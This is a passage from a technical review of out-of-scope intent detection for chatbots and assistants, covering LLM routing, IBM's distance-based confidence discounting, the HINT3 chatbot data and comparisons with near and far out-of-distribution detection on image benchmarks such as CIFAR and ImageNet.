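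Arora and colleagues also tried separating the choice of intent from the decision to reject. Mistral 7B first picks an intent, without a "none" option. The system then compares the model's internal representation of the request with those of that intent's training examples, and rejects the request if they are too different. On queries to the health shop Curekart, recall rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.6%. On the fantasy sports service PowerPlay11, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. The second step uses a distance score, so it has the same weakness as other distance scores on requests that resemble supported ones.

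### Taking the right answer off the list

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests whether models reject a query when the options include similar intents but not the correct one. For each of 300 in-scope CLINC150 queries, a keyword search ranked the intents by how closely their training queries matched the test query. The models had to choose one of the five highest-ranked wrong intents or answer "none". In a matched condition, the correct intent replaced one of the five, so "none" was the wrong answer. A separate test used 100 of CLINC150's collected out-of-scope queries, each with the five intents that the search ranked highest.

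Two of the models, Laya and Jev, specialize in choosing among options supplied with each request. The third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a small general-purpose language model from 2024. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Rejected, correct intent removed | Wrongly rejected, correct intent present | Rejected, collected out-of-scope queries | Wrongly rejected, in-scope queries in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
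| Laya | 86.0 | 27.7 | 92.0 | 30.4 |
| Jev | 63.7 | 3.3 | 77.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 3.7 | 67.0 | 2.8 |

Wrong rejections were about equally common in the two tests, but every model failed to reject more of the queries whose correct intent had been removed than of the collected queries. The gap was 6 points for Laya, 13 for Jev and 22 for Qwen. Giving a model a list of intents therefore does not remove the difference between near and far queries that Zhang and colleagues measured with fine-tuned classifiers. The gap may be somewhat too large, because some of CLINC150's intents overlap and one of the remaining five could be a defensible answer. But the collected queries also include near ones, which would make the gap too small.

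Longer lists of intents lowered recall for two models and raised it for a third. When the search supplied ten intents instead of two, Jev's recall on the collected queries fell from 84% to 75% and Qwen's from 85% to 63%. Laya's recall rose from 83% to 99%, but its wrong rejections also rose, from 15.2% to 48.8%.

The search may leave the right intent off a short list. It left out the right intent for 31 of the 300 in-scope queries when the list had two intents, and for five when it had ten. A model that correctly answers "none" to those 31 still refuses requests the assistant supports. With Jev, about 260 of the 300 queries could reach the right intent from a list of two, compared with 286 from a list of ten.

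Laya and Jev also output a probability for "none", which developers can compare with a threshold. Thresholds chosen for one task worked badly on others. With a threshold that the researchers chose using encyclopedia entries, Jev rejected 69.3% of texts in an emotion-labeling task even though the right label was available.

### Sending only doubtful requests to a large model

Large models are slower and more expensive than fine-tuned classifiers. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds per request for RoBERTa on their own hardware and 981 milliseconds for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. Many systems therefore use a small model for the easy requests and send the rest to a large one.

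If the small model takes time t on every request and passes a share s of them to the large model, which takes time T, the average time per request is t + sT. With s at 20% and Rodrigues and Vas's medians used in place of averages, the average time is 2.4 + 0.2 × 981, or about 199 milliseconds, and the cost falls to $0.05 per 1,000 requests. Customers whose requests go to the large model still wait about a second.

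Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. DistilBERT first assigns each request to a supported intent and cannot reject any. A clustering method then reconstructs the request's embedding from reference points learned on supported requests, and the reconstruction error serves as an uncertainty score. If the score is below a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's answer. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B receives the request with descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

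The fine-tuning data for Llama contains no out-of-scope queries. Each training query appears once with DistilBERT's top three intents and its correct label, and once with three randomly chosen wrong intents and the label "out of scope". Most random intents have little to do with the query, so they are easy to reject. But at test time, Llama receives the three intents that DistilBERT scores as most likely. Training on close wrong intents, like those in the 2026 benchmark, would probably prepare Llama better for out-of-scope queries that resemble supported ones.

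Zaera and colleagues tested the system on three public sets of real chatbot queries. The table shows results, in percent, at the lowest of their three thresholds, which sends the most requests to Llama. The last column shows the highest share of out-of-scope queries sent to Llama at any threshold.

| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope queries sent to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
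| SOFMattress | 84.0 | 75.9 | 98 |
| Curekart | 74.4 | 83.0 | 96 |
| PowerPlay11 | 74.8 | 55.7 | 98 |

Only Llama can reject a query, so recall cannot exceed the share of out-of-scope queries that reach it. Here nearly all of them did, so Llama made most of the errors. On Curekart, it rejected about 78% of the out-of-scope queries it received (74.4 / 96). With the highest threshold, only 70% of Curekart's out-of-scope queries reached Llama, which limited recall to at most 70%.

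Fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6% on a private set of queries to a deployed assistant, with every request going to Llama. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the rejections were still mistakes.

Routing is particularly risky for near queries, because the small model may not pass on the requests that most need checking by the large model. Suppose the router passes on 95% of far queries and 60% of near ones, and the large model rejects 95% of the far queries it receives and 70% of the near ones. The whole system then rejects 90% of far queries but only 42% of near ones. Even a perfect large model could not raise recall on near queries above 60%. Zaera and colleagues do not report results for near and far queries separately.

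Arora and colleagues had earlier run a small encoder several times on each request, with random parts of it switched off, and passed the request to a large model if the predictions varied. With ten runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, the average F1 score over six datasets was 0.696, compared with 0.736 when Haiku handled everything. The average time fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.0.

### Letting the small model shorten the list

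*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* also uses the small model to choose what goes into the large model's prompt. The researchers fine-tuned BERT five times on ten examples per intent and sent the large model the requests for which the five versions gave widely varying probabilities. The prompt lists only BERT's most probable intents, added in descending order until their probabilities total at least 85%. If BERT gave 0.60 to checking a balance, 0.30 to paying a bill and 0.10 to reporting a lost card, the prompt would list the first two.

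One of the two test corpora contains conversations between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot, with eight supported intents. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that its test set has 27 out-of-scope and 133 in-scope utterances. They also imply the counts below, except one, for which they give only an upper limit.

| System | Out-of-scope utterances rejected (of 27) | In-scope utterances wrongly rejected (of 133) |
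|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 23 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 7 | 5 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1, full list | 6 | 3 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1, shortened list | 9 | 4 |
| BERT, then Mixtral, full list | 2 | 1 |
| BERT, then Mixtral, shortened list | 15 | 32 |
| BERT, then Llama-3 70B, full list | 0 | at most 13 |
| BERT, then Llama-3 70B, shortened list | 2 | 4 |

The paper reports an out-of-scope F1 of 40.7% for BERT alone and 45.0% for DeepSeek-R1 with the shortened list. The scores are close, but BERT rejected almost half of the supported requests, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted two thirds of the unsupported ones.

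With the shortened list, all three large models rejected more of the out-of-scope utterances. Mixtral mostly rejected more utterances overall, including in-scope ones. The shortened list omitted the right intent in slightly under 10% of cases on the validation data, which can explain only some of Mixtral's 32 wrong rejections. DeepSeek-R1 improved by only three utterances.

F1 scores can be misleading when most systems do badly, as they did on the other corpus, which is dialogue from television shows with 30 intents. BERT alone had the highest out-of-scope F1 of the systems the researchers ran, 49.4%, compared with 35.1% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. But 38% of the corpus is out of scope, and if the test set has the same share, rejecting every utterance would score 55%. People who had seen ten examples per intent scored 62.8%, so the labels are hard to apply.

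The time savings were moderate. On the hospital corpus, Mixtral alone took 1.93 seconds per utterance, and the combined system took 1.10, including 0.065 for BERT. By the formula above, BERT passed about 54% of utterances to Mixtral, assuming the shorter prompts did not change Mixtral's speed. A small model trained on ten examples per intent makes uncertain predictions on too many requests to save much more time.

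### Why newer models reject more

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT accepted most out-of-scope queries when it was given a long list of supported intents. In 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the names of all 150 CLINC150 intents and rejected 85.6% of the collected out-of-scope queries. The comparison exaggerates the progress because Wang and colleagues measured recall on held-out intents, which are often closer to the supported intents than the collected queries are. Some of the improvement is probably real, and it could come from better language understanding, clearer statements of scope, or exposure to the test data.

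A language model can get better at classifying supported requests without getting much better at rejecting unsupported ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4 and kept the same 20 intents, in-scope accuracy rose from 74.8% to 87.5%, but out-of-scope recall rose only from 48.5% to 49.5%. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* found a similar gap between classification and rejection on encyclopedia entries with 13 possible types. Jev and Qwen chose the right type about 97% of the time when it was available. When it was missing, Jev answered "none" 82.4% of the time and Qwen only 25.0%. Picking the best option and judging whether it is good enough seem to be partly separate skills, and newer models may have improved at the second.

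The wording of the options also affects detection. In the same benchmark, replacing class names with codes such as "option_000", while keeping the descriptions, lowered Qwen's detection of missing answers by 20 points on news and 31 on encyclopedia entries. A "none" option worded to fit the task raised Laya's detection by 25 points on emotional texts but did not change Jev's or Qwen's. Each comparison used at most 20 texts, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

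Detectors that use a language model without giving it a list of categories do much worse on CLINC150. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* tested the likelihood ratio described earlier with two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope queries also flagged 56% of in-scope ones. GPT-5-mini, given written categories, caught 89.1% of out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejected 2.1% of in-scope ones. GPT-5-mini is a much newer model, so the difference can't be attributed to the written categories alone.

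It is hard to rule out that the models saw CLINC150 in training, because the dataset has been public since 2019 with its out-of-scope queries labeled. GPT-5-mini disagreed with several labels that appear to be wrong, which suggests that it was not just reciting them. Remembering which queries the dataset marks as out of scope would not help a model in the test that removes the correct intent. Recall was lower in that test, which could mean that prior exposure inflated the other scores or that queries resembling supported ones are harder to reject.

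Private data avoid this problem, but the available results come from older models. Arora and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku on three internal Amazon datasets of shopping questions. It rejected 96.1% of out-of-scope queries in one, 59.3% in another and 3.6% in the third. In the third dataset, the queries came from a question-and-answer forum and the training examples from a shopping assistant. Larger current models may well do better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which are small and inexpensive. A fair test would need out-of-scope queries that resemble supported ones and were written after the models' training data were collected.

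## Real user queries and deployed assistants

Few organizations publish what people ask their assistants. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), a study of a chatbot for manufacturing procurement, used BANKING77, a dataset of banking questions, and CLINC150 in place of real procurement conversations because Axya, its industry partner, cannot share customer conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons. The evidence from real use comes from a handful of companies that chose what to release.

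### IBM's platform and its customers

Qian and colleagues worked on an IBM platform for building virtual assistants, which had more than 10,000 customers and over 100,000 customer-specific models in service. The designers of these assistants usually have no background in machine learning. They expect an assistant to recognize when a request on a related topic is unsupported, but they often supply few examples per intent and no out-of-scope examples.

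The platform also has tight time limits. Designers work by trial and error, so the out-of-scope detector has to train within a minute. Each query has to pass through all the language components, including the spellchecker, in 10 milliseconds. Claude Haiku 4.5 takes about a second per request, which would be roughly a hundred times too slow.

The platform rejects a request when its final confidence is below 0.2. Designers can change this threshold, but only a small fraction try, so the default has to work for assistants with very different lists of intents.

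### Discounting confidence by distance

IBM's method lowers the classifier's confidence when a request is unlike anything in the training data. For each in-scope example, the system stores a mixture of the example's embedding and the mean embedding of its intent. It also stores the embeddings of any out-of-scope examples. When a request arrives, the system finds the nearest stored example and computes the cosine distance d, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If that example is out of scope, the system adds a constant to d. It then computes

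final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × confidence,

where f(d) = d if d is at least 0.5, and f(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(d − 0.5))) if d is smaller.

The second case is meant to discount close requests by less than d, but the printed formula does this only if the constant a is large enough. The curve bends upward below 0.5 and has a slope of a/4 at 0.5, so if a is 4 or less, f(d) is larger than d at every distance below 0.5. Close requests then lose more confidence than under a plain linear discount. At a distance of 0.3, for example, the discount is 0.45 if a is 1 and 0.12 if a is 10. Qian and colleagues say that a can be tuned but do not give its value.

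The table applies the formula with a = 10. The first three requests and their confidences come from an illustration in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024). The alert's confidence is 0.88, as before. The distances and the constant of 0.5 in the last row are invented.

| Request | Confidence | Distance | Discount | Final confidence | Result at 0.2 |
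|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the balance in my bank? | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.97 | accepted |
| What's the weather like tomorrow? | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | rejected |
| How do I balance on the river bank? | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | accepted |
| warn me when my balance is low | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.78 | accepted |
| the same, with an out-of-scope example nearest | 0.88 | 0.30 + 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 | rejected |

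Without the discount, the weather question would have passed the threshold. The river bank question still passes, because a request with a confidence of 0.94 must be about 0.79 away from every stored example before its final confidence drops below 0.2. Near queries are usually much closer than that. The system rejects the balance alert only when a stored out-of-scope example is closer to it than any supported one. For near queries, the method therefore depends on out-of-scope examples that many designers never supply.

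### Why near examples did not teach general rejection

Qian and colleagues compared this method to adding an extra "none of these" class. They took the out-of-scope training examples and the near test queries from the same removed intents, and the far test queries from elsewhere. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Near recall | In-scope accuracy, near test | Far recall | In-scope accuracy, far test |
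|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 92.76 | 90.36 | 32.69 | 89.41 |
| Discounting | 80.81 | 88.04 | 71.43 | 85.72 |

The removed intents were often narrow. In a dataset of programming questions, the out-of-scope examples were all about Python. In ROSTD, they were requests to set, cancel or show reminders. A classifier can learn such a narrow class as if it were another supported intent, and the near recall of 92.76% is close to the accuracy on supported intents.

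Suppose the banking assistant's extra class was trained on requests for balance alerts and mortgages. The question about rain had logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three supported intents. It doesn't resemble an alert or mortgage request either, so its logit for the extra class might be −1, and the assistant would show the customer's balance. Training didn't require the extra class's logit to rise for unfamiliar requests in general. Discounting does better here because it lowers the confidence for any request far from all the stored examples.

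Each method's near recall is an average over 13 dataset variants, and its far recall is an average over the eight that have far test queries. Three of those eight come from HINT3, a difficult collection of real chatbot messages, but HINT3 does not explain the extra class's low far recall. The extra class averaged 41% recall on all of HINT3's out-of-scope queries. Given the mix of near and far queries, its far recall there was probably between 31% and 48%, which means it averaged only 23% to 34% on the other five variants.

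The figures for discounting may also come from different thresholds. Its in-scope accuracy was 88.04% when all the out-of-scope queries in the test were near ones and 86.43% when the test included both kinds, although the in-scope queries were apparently the same. With a fixed threshold, adding out-of-scope queries could not have changed in-scope accuracy.

### HINT3: first messages to three chatbots

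*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) released the first messages that users sent over 15 days to three live chatbots from Haptik, a company that runs chatbots for other businesses. Domain experts wrote the training queries after studying earlier messages, but they wrote no out-of-scope examples. The last column gives the best result among five systems at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which rejects few requests.

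| Chatbot | Intents | Training queries | In-scope test queries | Out-of-scope test queries | Agreement between annotators (%) | Best in-scope accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| Curekart (health products) | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| PowerPlay11 (fantasy sports) | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 73.4 | 66.5 |

About 60% of the test messages are out of scope, far more than in CLINC150. Some of these may be requests the chatbots support, because the annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mix of languages as out of scope. The annotators also disagreed on a fifth to a quarter of the messages, often because intents overlapped. In *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations* (2020), the most accurate commercial service, Watson Assistant, averaged 73.8% on the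 in-scope messages at the same threshold.

HINT3 includes near queries that no designer had planned for. During the Covid-19 lockdown, a customer asked the mattress shop, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" All four commercial or open-source platforms in the test assigned this to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode. Holding out intents from a planned set cannot produce an example like this. Qian and colleagues count all of HINT3's original out-of-scope messages as far, so their far results include some near queries.

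Every method in the IBM test did much worse on HINT3 than elsewhere. The figures for the other ten variants were calculated from the published averages, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Recall, other ten | Recall, HINT3 | AUROC, other ten | AUROC, HINT3 | In-scope accuracy, HINT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 71.9 | 41.2 | – | – | 74.7 |
| Threshold on top confidence | 71.6 | 43.7 | 90.7 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
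| Separate in-or-out classifier | 84.9 | 38.4 | 94.8 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Discounting | 86.6 | 54.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 69.4 |

On HINT3, discounting had the highest recall, 54.94%, and the highest AUROC, 82.83%, but also the lowest in-scope accuracy. At the threshold that accepted 95% of supported requests, it accepted 71% of unsupported ones. The separate classifier was almost as good as discounting on the other datasets, but its recall fell by more than half on HINT3. HINT3 differs from those datasets in several ways, including its small training sets, disputed labels and informal writing, so it is unclear from the scores how much each contributes to the difference in results.

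Later systems reject more out-of-scope messages. Zaera and colleagues tested a combination of DistilBERT and a fine-tuned Llama model, which rejected 74% to 84% of those in HINT3. That test was somewhat different because Qian and colleagues had also removed some of the supported intents. Zaera and colleagues also labeled 6,492 real utterances from their own company's assistant, which handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Sending more of these utterances to Llama without fine-tuning lowered the F1 score from 0.831 to 0.748. With fine-tuning, the score stayed between 0.850 and 0.857 regardless of how many went to Llama.

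### Supported requests in unfamiliar words

Real users also phrase supported requests in ways the training examples do not cover. To test classifiers on such rewordings, Khosla and Gangadharaiah matched intents that appear under different names in several public datasets. They found 16 groups of matching intents, one of which contains CLINC150's "alarm", HWU64's "alarm_set" and ROSTD's "alarm/set_alarm". The wordings in these groups include "wake me up after 2 hours" for an alarm and "should i take my raincoat with me now" for the weather.

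The table gives average F1 on the supported intents, in percent. In the first pair of columns, the training queries come from 14 CLINC150 intents. In the second, they come from 12 intents in HWU64 and MASSIVE, another dataset for voice assistants.

| Detector | CLINC150, same source | CLINC150, other sources | HWU64 and MASSIVE, same source | HWU64 and MASSIVE, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
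| Maximum softmax probability | 88.2 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.1 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| ADB | 88.7 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| ODIST | 90.1 | 71.0 | 90.1 | 83.1 |
| DCLOOS | 92.2 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 80.1 |

DCLOOS scored best on familiar wording but worst on unfamiliar wording. It trains on artificial out-of-scope examples, including mixtures of embeddings from different intents. These mixtures lie between the intents, where reworded requests may also fall. Artificial examples do not always lead to a larger drop on unfamiliar wording, since ODIST also trains on them and its scores fell slightly less than those of Mahalanobis distance, which uses none.

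With only five training examples per intent, rewording the requests lowered scores less. The score using Mahalanobis distance fell from 83.5% to 67.0% on the CLINC150 intents and stayed at 73.1% on the others. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that models trained on few examples fit them less closely and so generalize better. But full training still gave higher scores on the reworded requests, at 71.9% and 84.3%, so training on fewer examples narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the score on familiar wording.

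Arora and colleagues found a similar weakness with real messages. They removed training queries that meant much the same as one they kept. This would make little difference to a system that understood the meaning, but BERT's in-scope accuracy on the mattress chatbot fell from 73.5% to 57.1%. Part of the loss was probably due to the smaller training set, which shrank from 328 queries to 180. On Curekart, where the set shrank from 600 to 413, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

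Wrong rejections were also common in the smartwatch assistant that Schneider and colleagues studied, where they outnumbered correct rejections of clear requests by seven to one. Many of the wrongly rejected requests had broad intents, such as general knowledge, creative writing and news. Fewer were for timers or health measurements, which people request in more predictable words.

Speech recognition also introduces unfamiliar wordings. One German-speaking user asked about cups of coffee ("Tassen"), but the transcript read "Tasten" (buttons). The researchers used only the transcript of each utterance, without the rest of the conversation, to judge what the user wanted. Three annotators who labeled the same 350 utterances agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa of 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

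Schneider and colleagues then tried to recover the supported requests by classifying the rejected utterances a second time. They trained two classifiers on labeled fallbacks. The first, a simple classifier on sentence embeddings, removed accidental recordings, and the second chose among the assistant's 18 skills, "unavailable" and "unclear". The first kept 90% of the intended utterances, and the second sorted 84% correctly. Together they would handle about three quarters of the intended requests correctly, if their errors are independent. But the first classifier's precision was 81%, so about 190 of the 2,138 accidental recordings would get through, and some of those could trigger an action nobody asked for. Nobody has yet measured whether this second pass helps users complete their tasks.

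### Thresholds and live traffic

A badly chosen threshold can also cause wrong rejections. Khosla and Gangadharaiah tested cosine similarity on a version of BANKING77 with both near and far out-of-scope queries. Its F1 on supported intents was 6.0% when they chose the threshold with the classifier's tuning queries and 79.9% when they used queries set aside for the purpose, though its AUROC was about 93.5% in both cases. For maximum softmax probability, the choice of queries made almost no difference.

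The tuned classifier had overfitted the validation queries. On CLINC150, no in-scope validation query had a Mahalanobis distance above about 3,000, but many in-scope test queries did. A threshold near 3,000 would therefore accept the in-scope validation queries but reject those test queries. Choosing the threshold on queries kept out of tuning fixes this when they resemble the test queries. Real users' wording may differ from both, so developers would ideally check the threshold on real requests too.

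Before IBM released its new detector, Qian and colleagues ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic without showing the results to users. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence changed by less than 10%. This stability mattered to customers because designers write rules that use confidence to decide when to ask a follow-up question or call in a human agent.

The queries had no labels, so the check measures stability, not correctness. A detector that repeated all of the old one's errors would have passed. Even a small change can alter a decision: a drop from 0.21 to 0.19 is less than 10% but crosses the default threshold. For a chatbot that handles a million queries a month, the remaining 15% could be up to 150,000 queries with larger changes, and the published figures do not show how many of those were improvements.

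### What happens after a rejection

The harm from a wrong rejection depends on what the system does next. *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's job search, where a small language model routes each query. Queries with unsupported or unclear intent go to an ordinary keyword search, so users still get a list of jobs when the model wrongly rejects their query. This makes C_f small in the earlier cost formula, which justifies rejecting more readily. Halving C_f would lower the 10% cutoff in that example to about 5%. LinkedIn also has a larger model rescore a sample of live queries every day, which can reveal changes in what people ask. The rescoring does not replace human labels because it depends on the larger model's judgment.

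Customer service assistants usually hand difficult conversations to a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a redesigned assistant, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one. Replies that sent a user to a human agent on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of turns, and replies that offered a human agent fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of conversations that reached a person changed little, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which the paper takes as evidence that the new version was not withholding help from people who needed it. A company counting escalation replies would therefore have greatly overestimated the work saved. The share of users who solved their problem without an agent rose by 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12.

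## Comparison with near-shift results on images

Energy scores and Mahalanobis distance came to intent detection from image classification, where researchers routinely report near and far cases separately. Their results help separate the problems with near queries that are specific to language from those that affect classifiers in general.

### Two sets of small photographs

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are collections of photographs 32 pixels wide. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, such as sunflowers, turtles, buses and pickup trucks. CIFAR-10 has ten other classes, including cats, automobiles and trucks. In the standard near test, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 has to reject photographs from CIFAR-10. It has to accept pickup trucks but reject other trucks, much as an assistant may support questions about a bill's amount but not its due date. A common far test uses SVHN, a set of photographed house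 numbers.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that the best earlier AUROC was about 85% on the near test and close to 99% on the far one. The near test is also hard for people; the researchers reached 95.9% when they sorted 3,780 of the photographs by hand.

### Where Mahalanobis distance fails

Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 from scratch and examined each direction of its embedding space. CIFAR-10 images lay farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images did in the 120 directions with the most variance, but not in the rest. The remaining directions still contributed much of the total distance, which made the two sets of images harder to tell apart. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, removed most of that contribution.

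The table shows AUROC in percent, with the paper's results on intents for comparison.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Model | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, not fine-tuned | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| CLINC150, its out-of-scope queries | BERT, not fine-tuned | 75.5 | 92.0 |
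| CLINC150, its out-of-scope queries | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 |

With the classifier trained from scratch, the relative distance gained 6 points, but most of that gain only brought the distance score level with the simplest baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which scored 80.1%. For both images and requests, the correction helped the pretrained models in the table a great deal before fine-tuning and slightly hurt them afterward. However, BiT, another pretrained image model, still gained 3 points after fine-tuning.

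The informative directions differ between the two fields. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope queries stood out in the directions after the first 150, where in-scope queries hardly vary. In the image classifier, the low-variance directions mostly added noise. Discounting these directions could therefore help an image detector by reducing noise, but hurt an intent detector by removing useful evidence.

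### Large pretrained models

Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large labeled image collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the share of familiar images that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flags as unfamiliar at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. All figures are percentages.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, softmax probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Familiar images flagged |
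|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 18.7 |
| SVHN house numbers | 97.2 | 97.8 | 8.4 |
| Textures | 96.3 | 99.0 | 4.3 |
| Places365 scenes | 88.4 | 94.0 | 29.2 |

The AUROC gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers shrank to less than 2 points, but the detector still flagged more than twice as many familiar images in the near test.

Some of the remaining errors came from the data. The CIFAR-10 images that the model rated most familiar included a fox labeled as a cat and a kangaroo labeled as a deer. CIFAR-10's automobiles also include many vans, which CIFAR-100 counts as buses. The model rated a few house numbers as familiar because their wiggly digits resembled worms. Like the question about keeping one's balance on a bike, these images share only a surface feature with a supported class.

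Training a final layer with a few examples of what to reject raised AUROC considerably, to 98.7% with one image from each of the ten unfamiliar classes and 99.5% with ten images from each. As with the intent classifiers trained on ChatGPT's questions, the test examples came from the same source as the added training examples, so neither result shows how well the detector would handle kinds of outliers missing from its training examples.

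### The length of an embedding

Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which assumes that each class's embeddings spread out around their mean in the same way. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that many image classifiers violate this assumption because the lengths of their embeddings vary too much within and between classes. In one such classifier, images with short embeddings got small distances whether or not the images were familiar. When Müller and Hein shrank the embeddings of unfamiliar images to about half their length, without changing their direction, the detector accepted all of them.

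The remedy is to divide each embedding h by its length ‖h‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 classifiers trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Their near test sets were SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far sets included textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

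| Score | Near sets (%) | Far sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| Energy | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Nearest neighbors | 69.5 | 35.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 52.9 | 23.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 53.3 | 29.3 |

Normalization helped with both near and far images, but the average detector still accepted more than half of the near ones. The relative distance helped with near images and slightly hurt with far ones. Once the embeddings were normalized, it did not improve results on near images any further.

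Normalization does not help every model. One Vision Transformer, trained with carefully tuned augmentation and regularization, already had embeddings of fairly similar length. Normalizing them raised the share of NINCO images the model accepted from 31.3% to 35.7%.

### A 2026 benchmark built from labeling errors

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet-1k's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a kind of fish, labeled as an electric ray. Because these unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't recognize them by their source.

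The paper tested eight trained classifiers with 21 scores each. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best combination of classifier and score accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. The weakest classifier accepted 80.2% even with its best score. Every method in the paper, including those that use image-text models, accepted at least 51%.

The images are hard partly because people checking ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for a familiar class. More than half show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed. Similarly, Larson and colleagues included among CLINC150's out-of-scope queries some that workers had written for a supported intent but that matched none. Those queries could make a useful near test if someone separated them from the rest.

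Near examples are also difficult to label. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabeling project had assigned to no class. Of these, 655 were out of scope, 962 contained a familiar class, and the annotators could not decide on the other 980, even with reverse image search and written descriptions from GPT-5.4.

### What the two fields have in common

Near cases are usually harder to detect than far ones in both text and images. Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier accepted near banking queries about seven times as often as far ones, and the image classifiers above show a similar gap. Changing the test set can affect results more than changing the detection score. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports AUROCs between 74.7% and 80.6% for five detection scores on SSB-hard, a near set, using one ImageNet classifier. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability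 rose from 76.9% on SSB-hard to 94.0% on iNaturalist, a far set.

There are exceptions in which the energy score detected near images better than far ones. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), its AUROC was 64.8% on near sets and 52.6% on far ones, barely better than guessing. Müller and Hein found a smaller gap with a ResNet50 classifier, where energy accepted 95.0% of near images and 96.5% of far ones. A score that fails this badly on far images probably doesn't suit the model, so these results are weak evidence that near images are easier to detect.

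Better pretraining helps in both fields. Five of Müller and Hein's mid-sized models come in versions with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With normalized Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained versions accepted near images 13 to 20 percentage points less often. On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance also worked better with RoBERTa than with a convolutional network.

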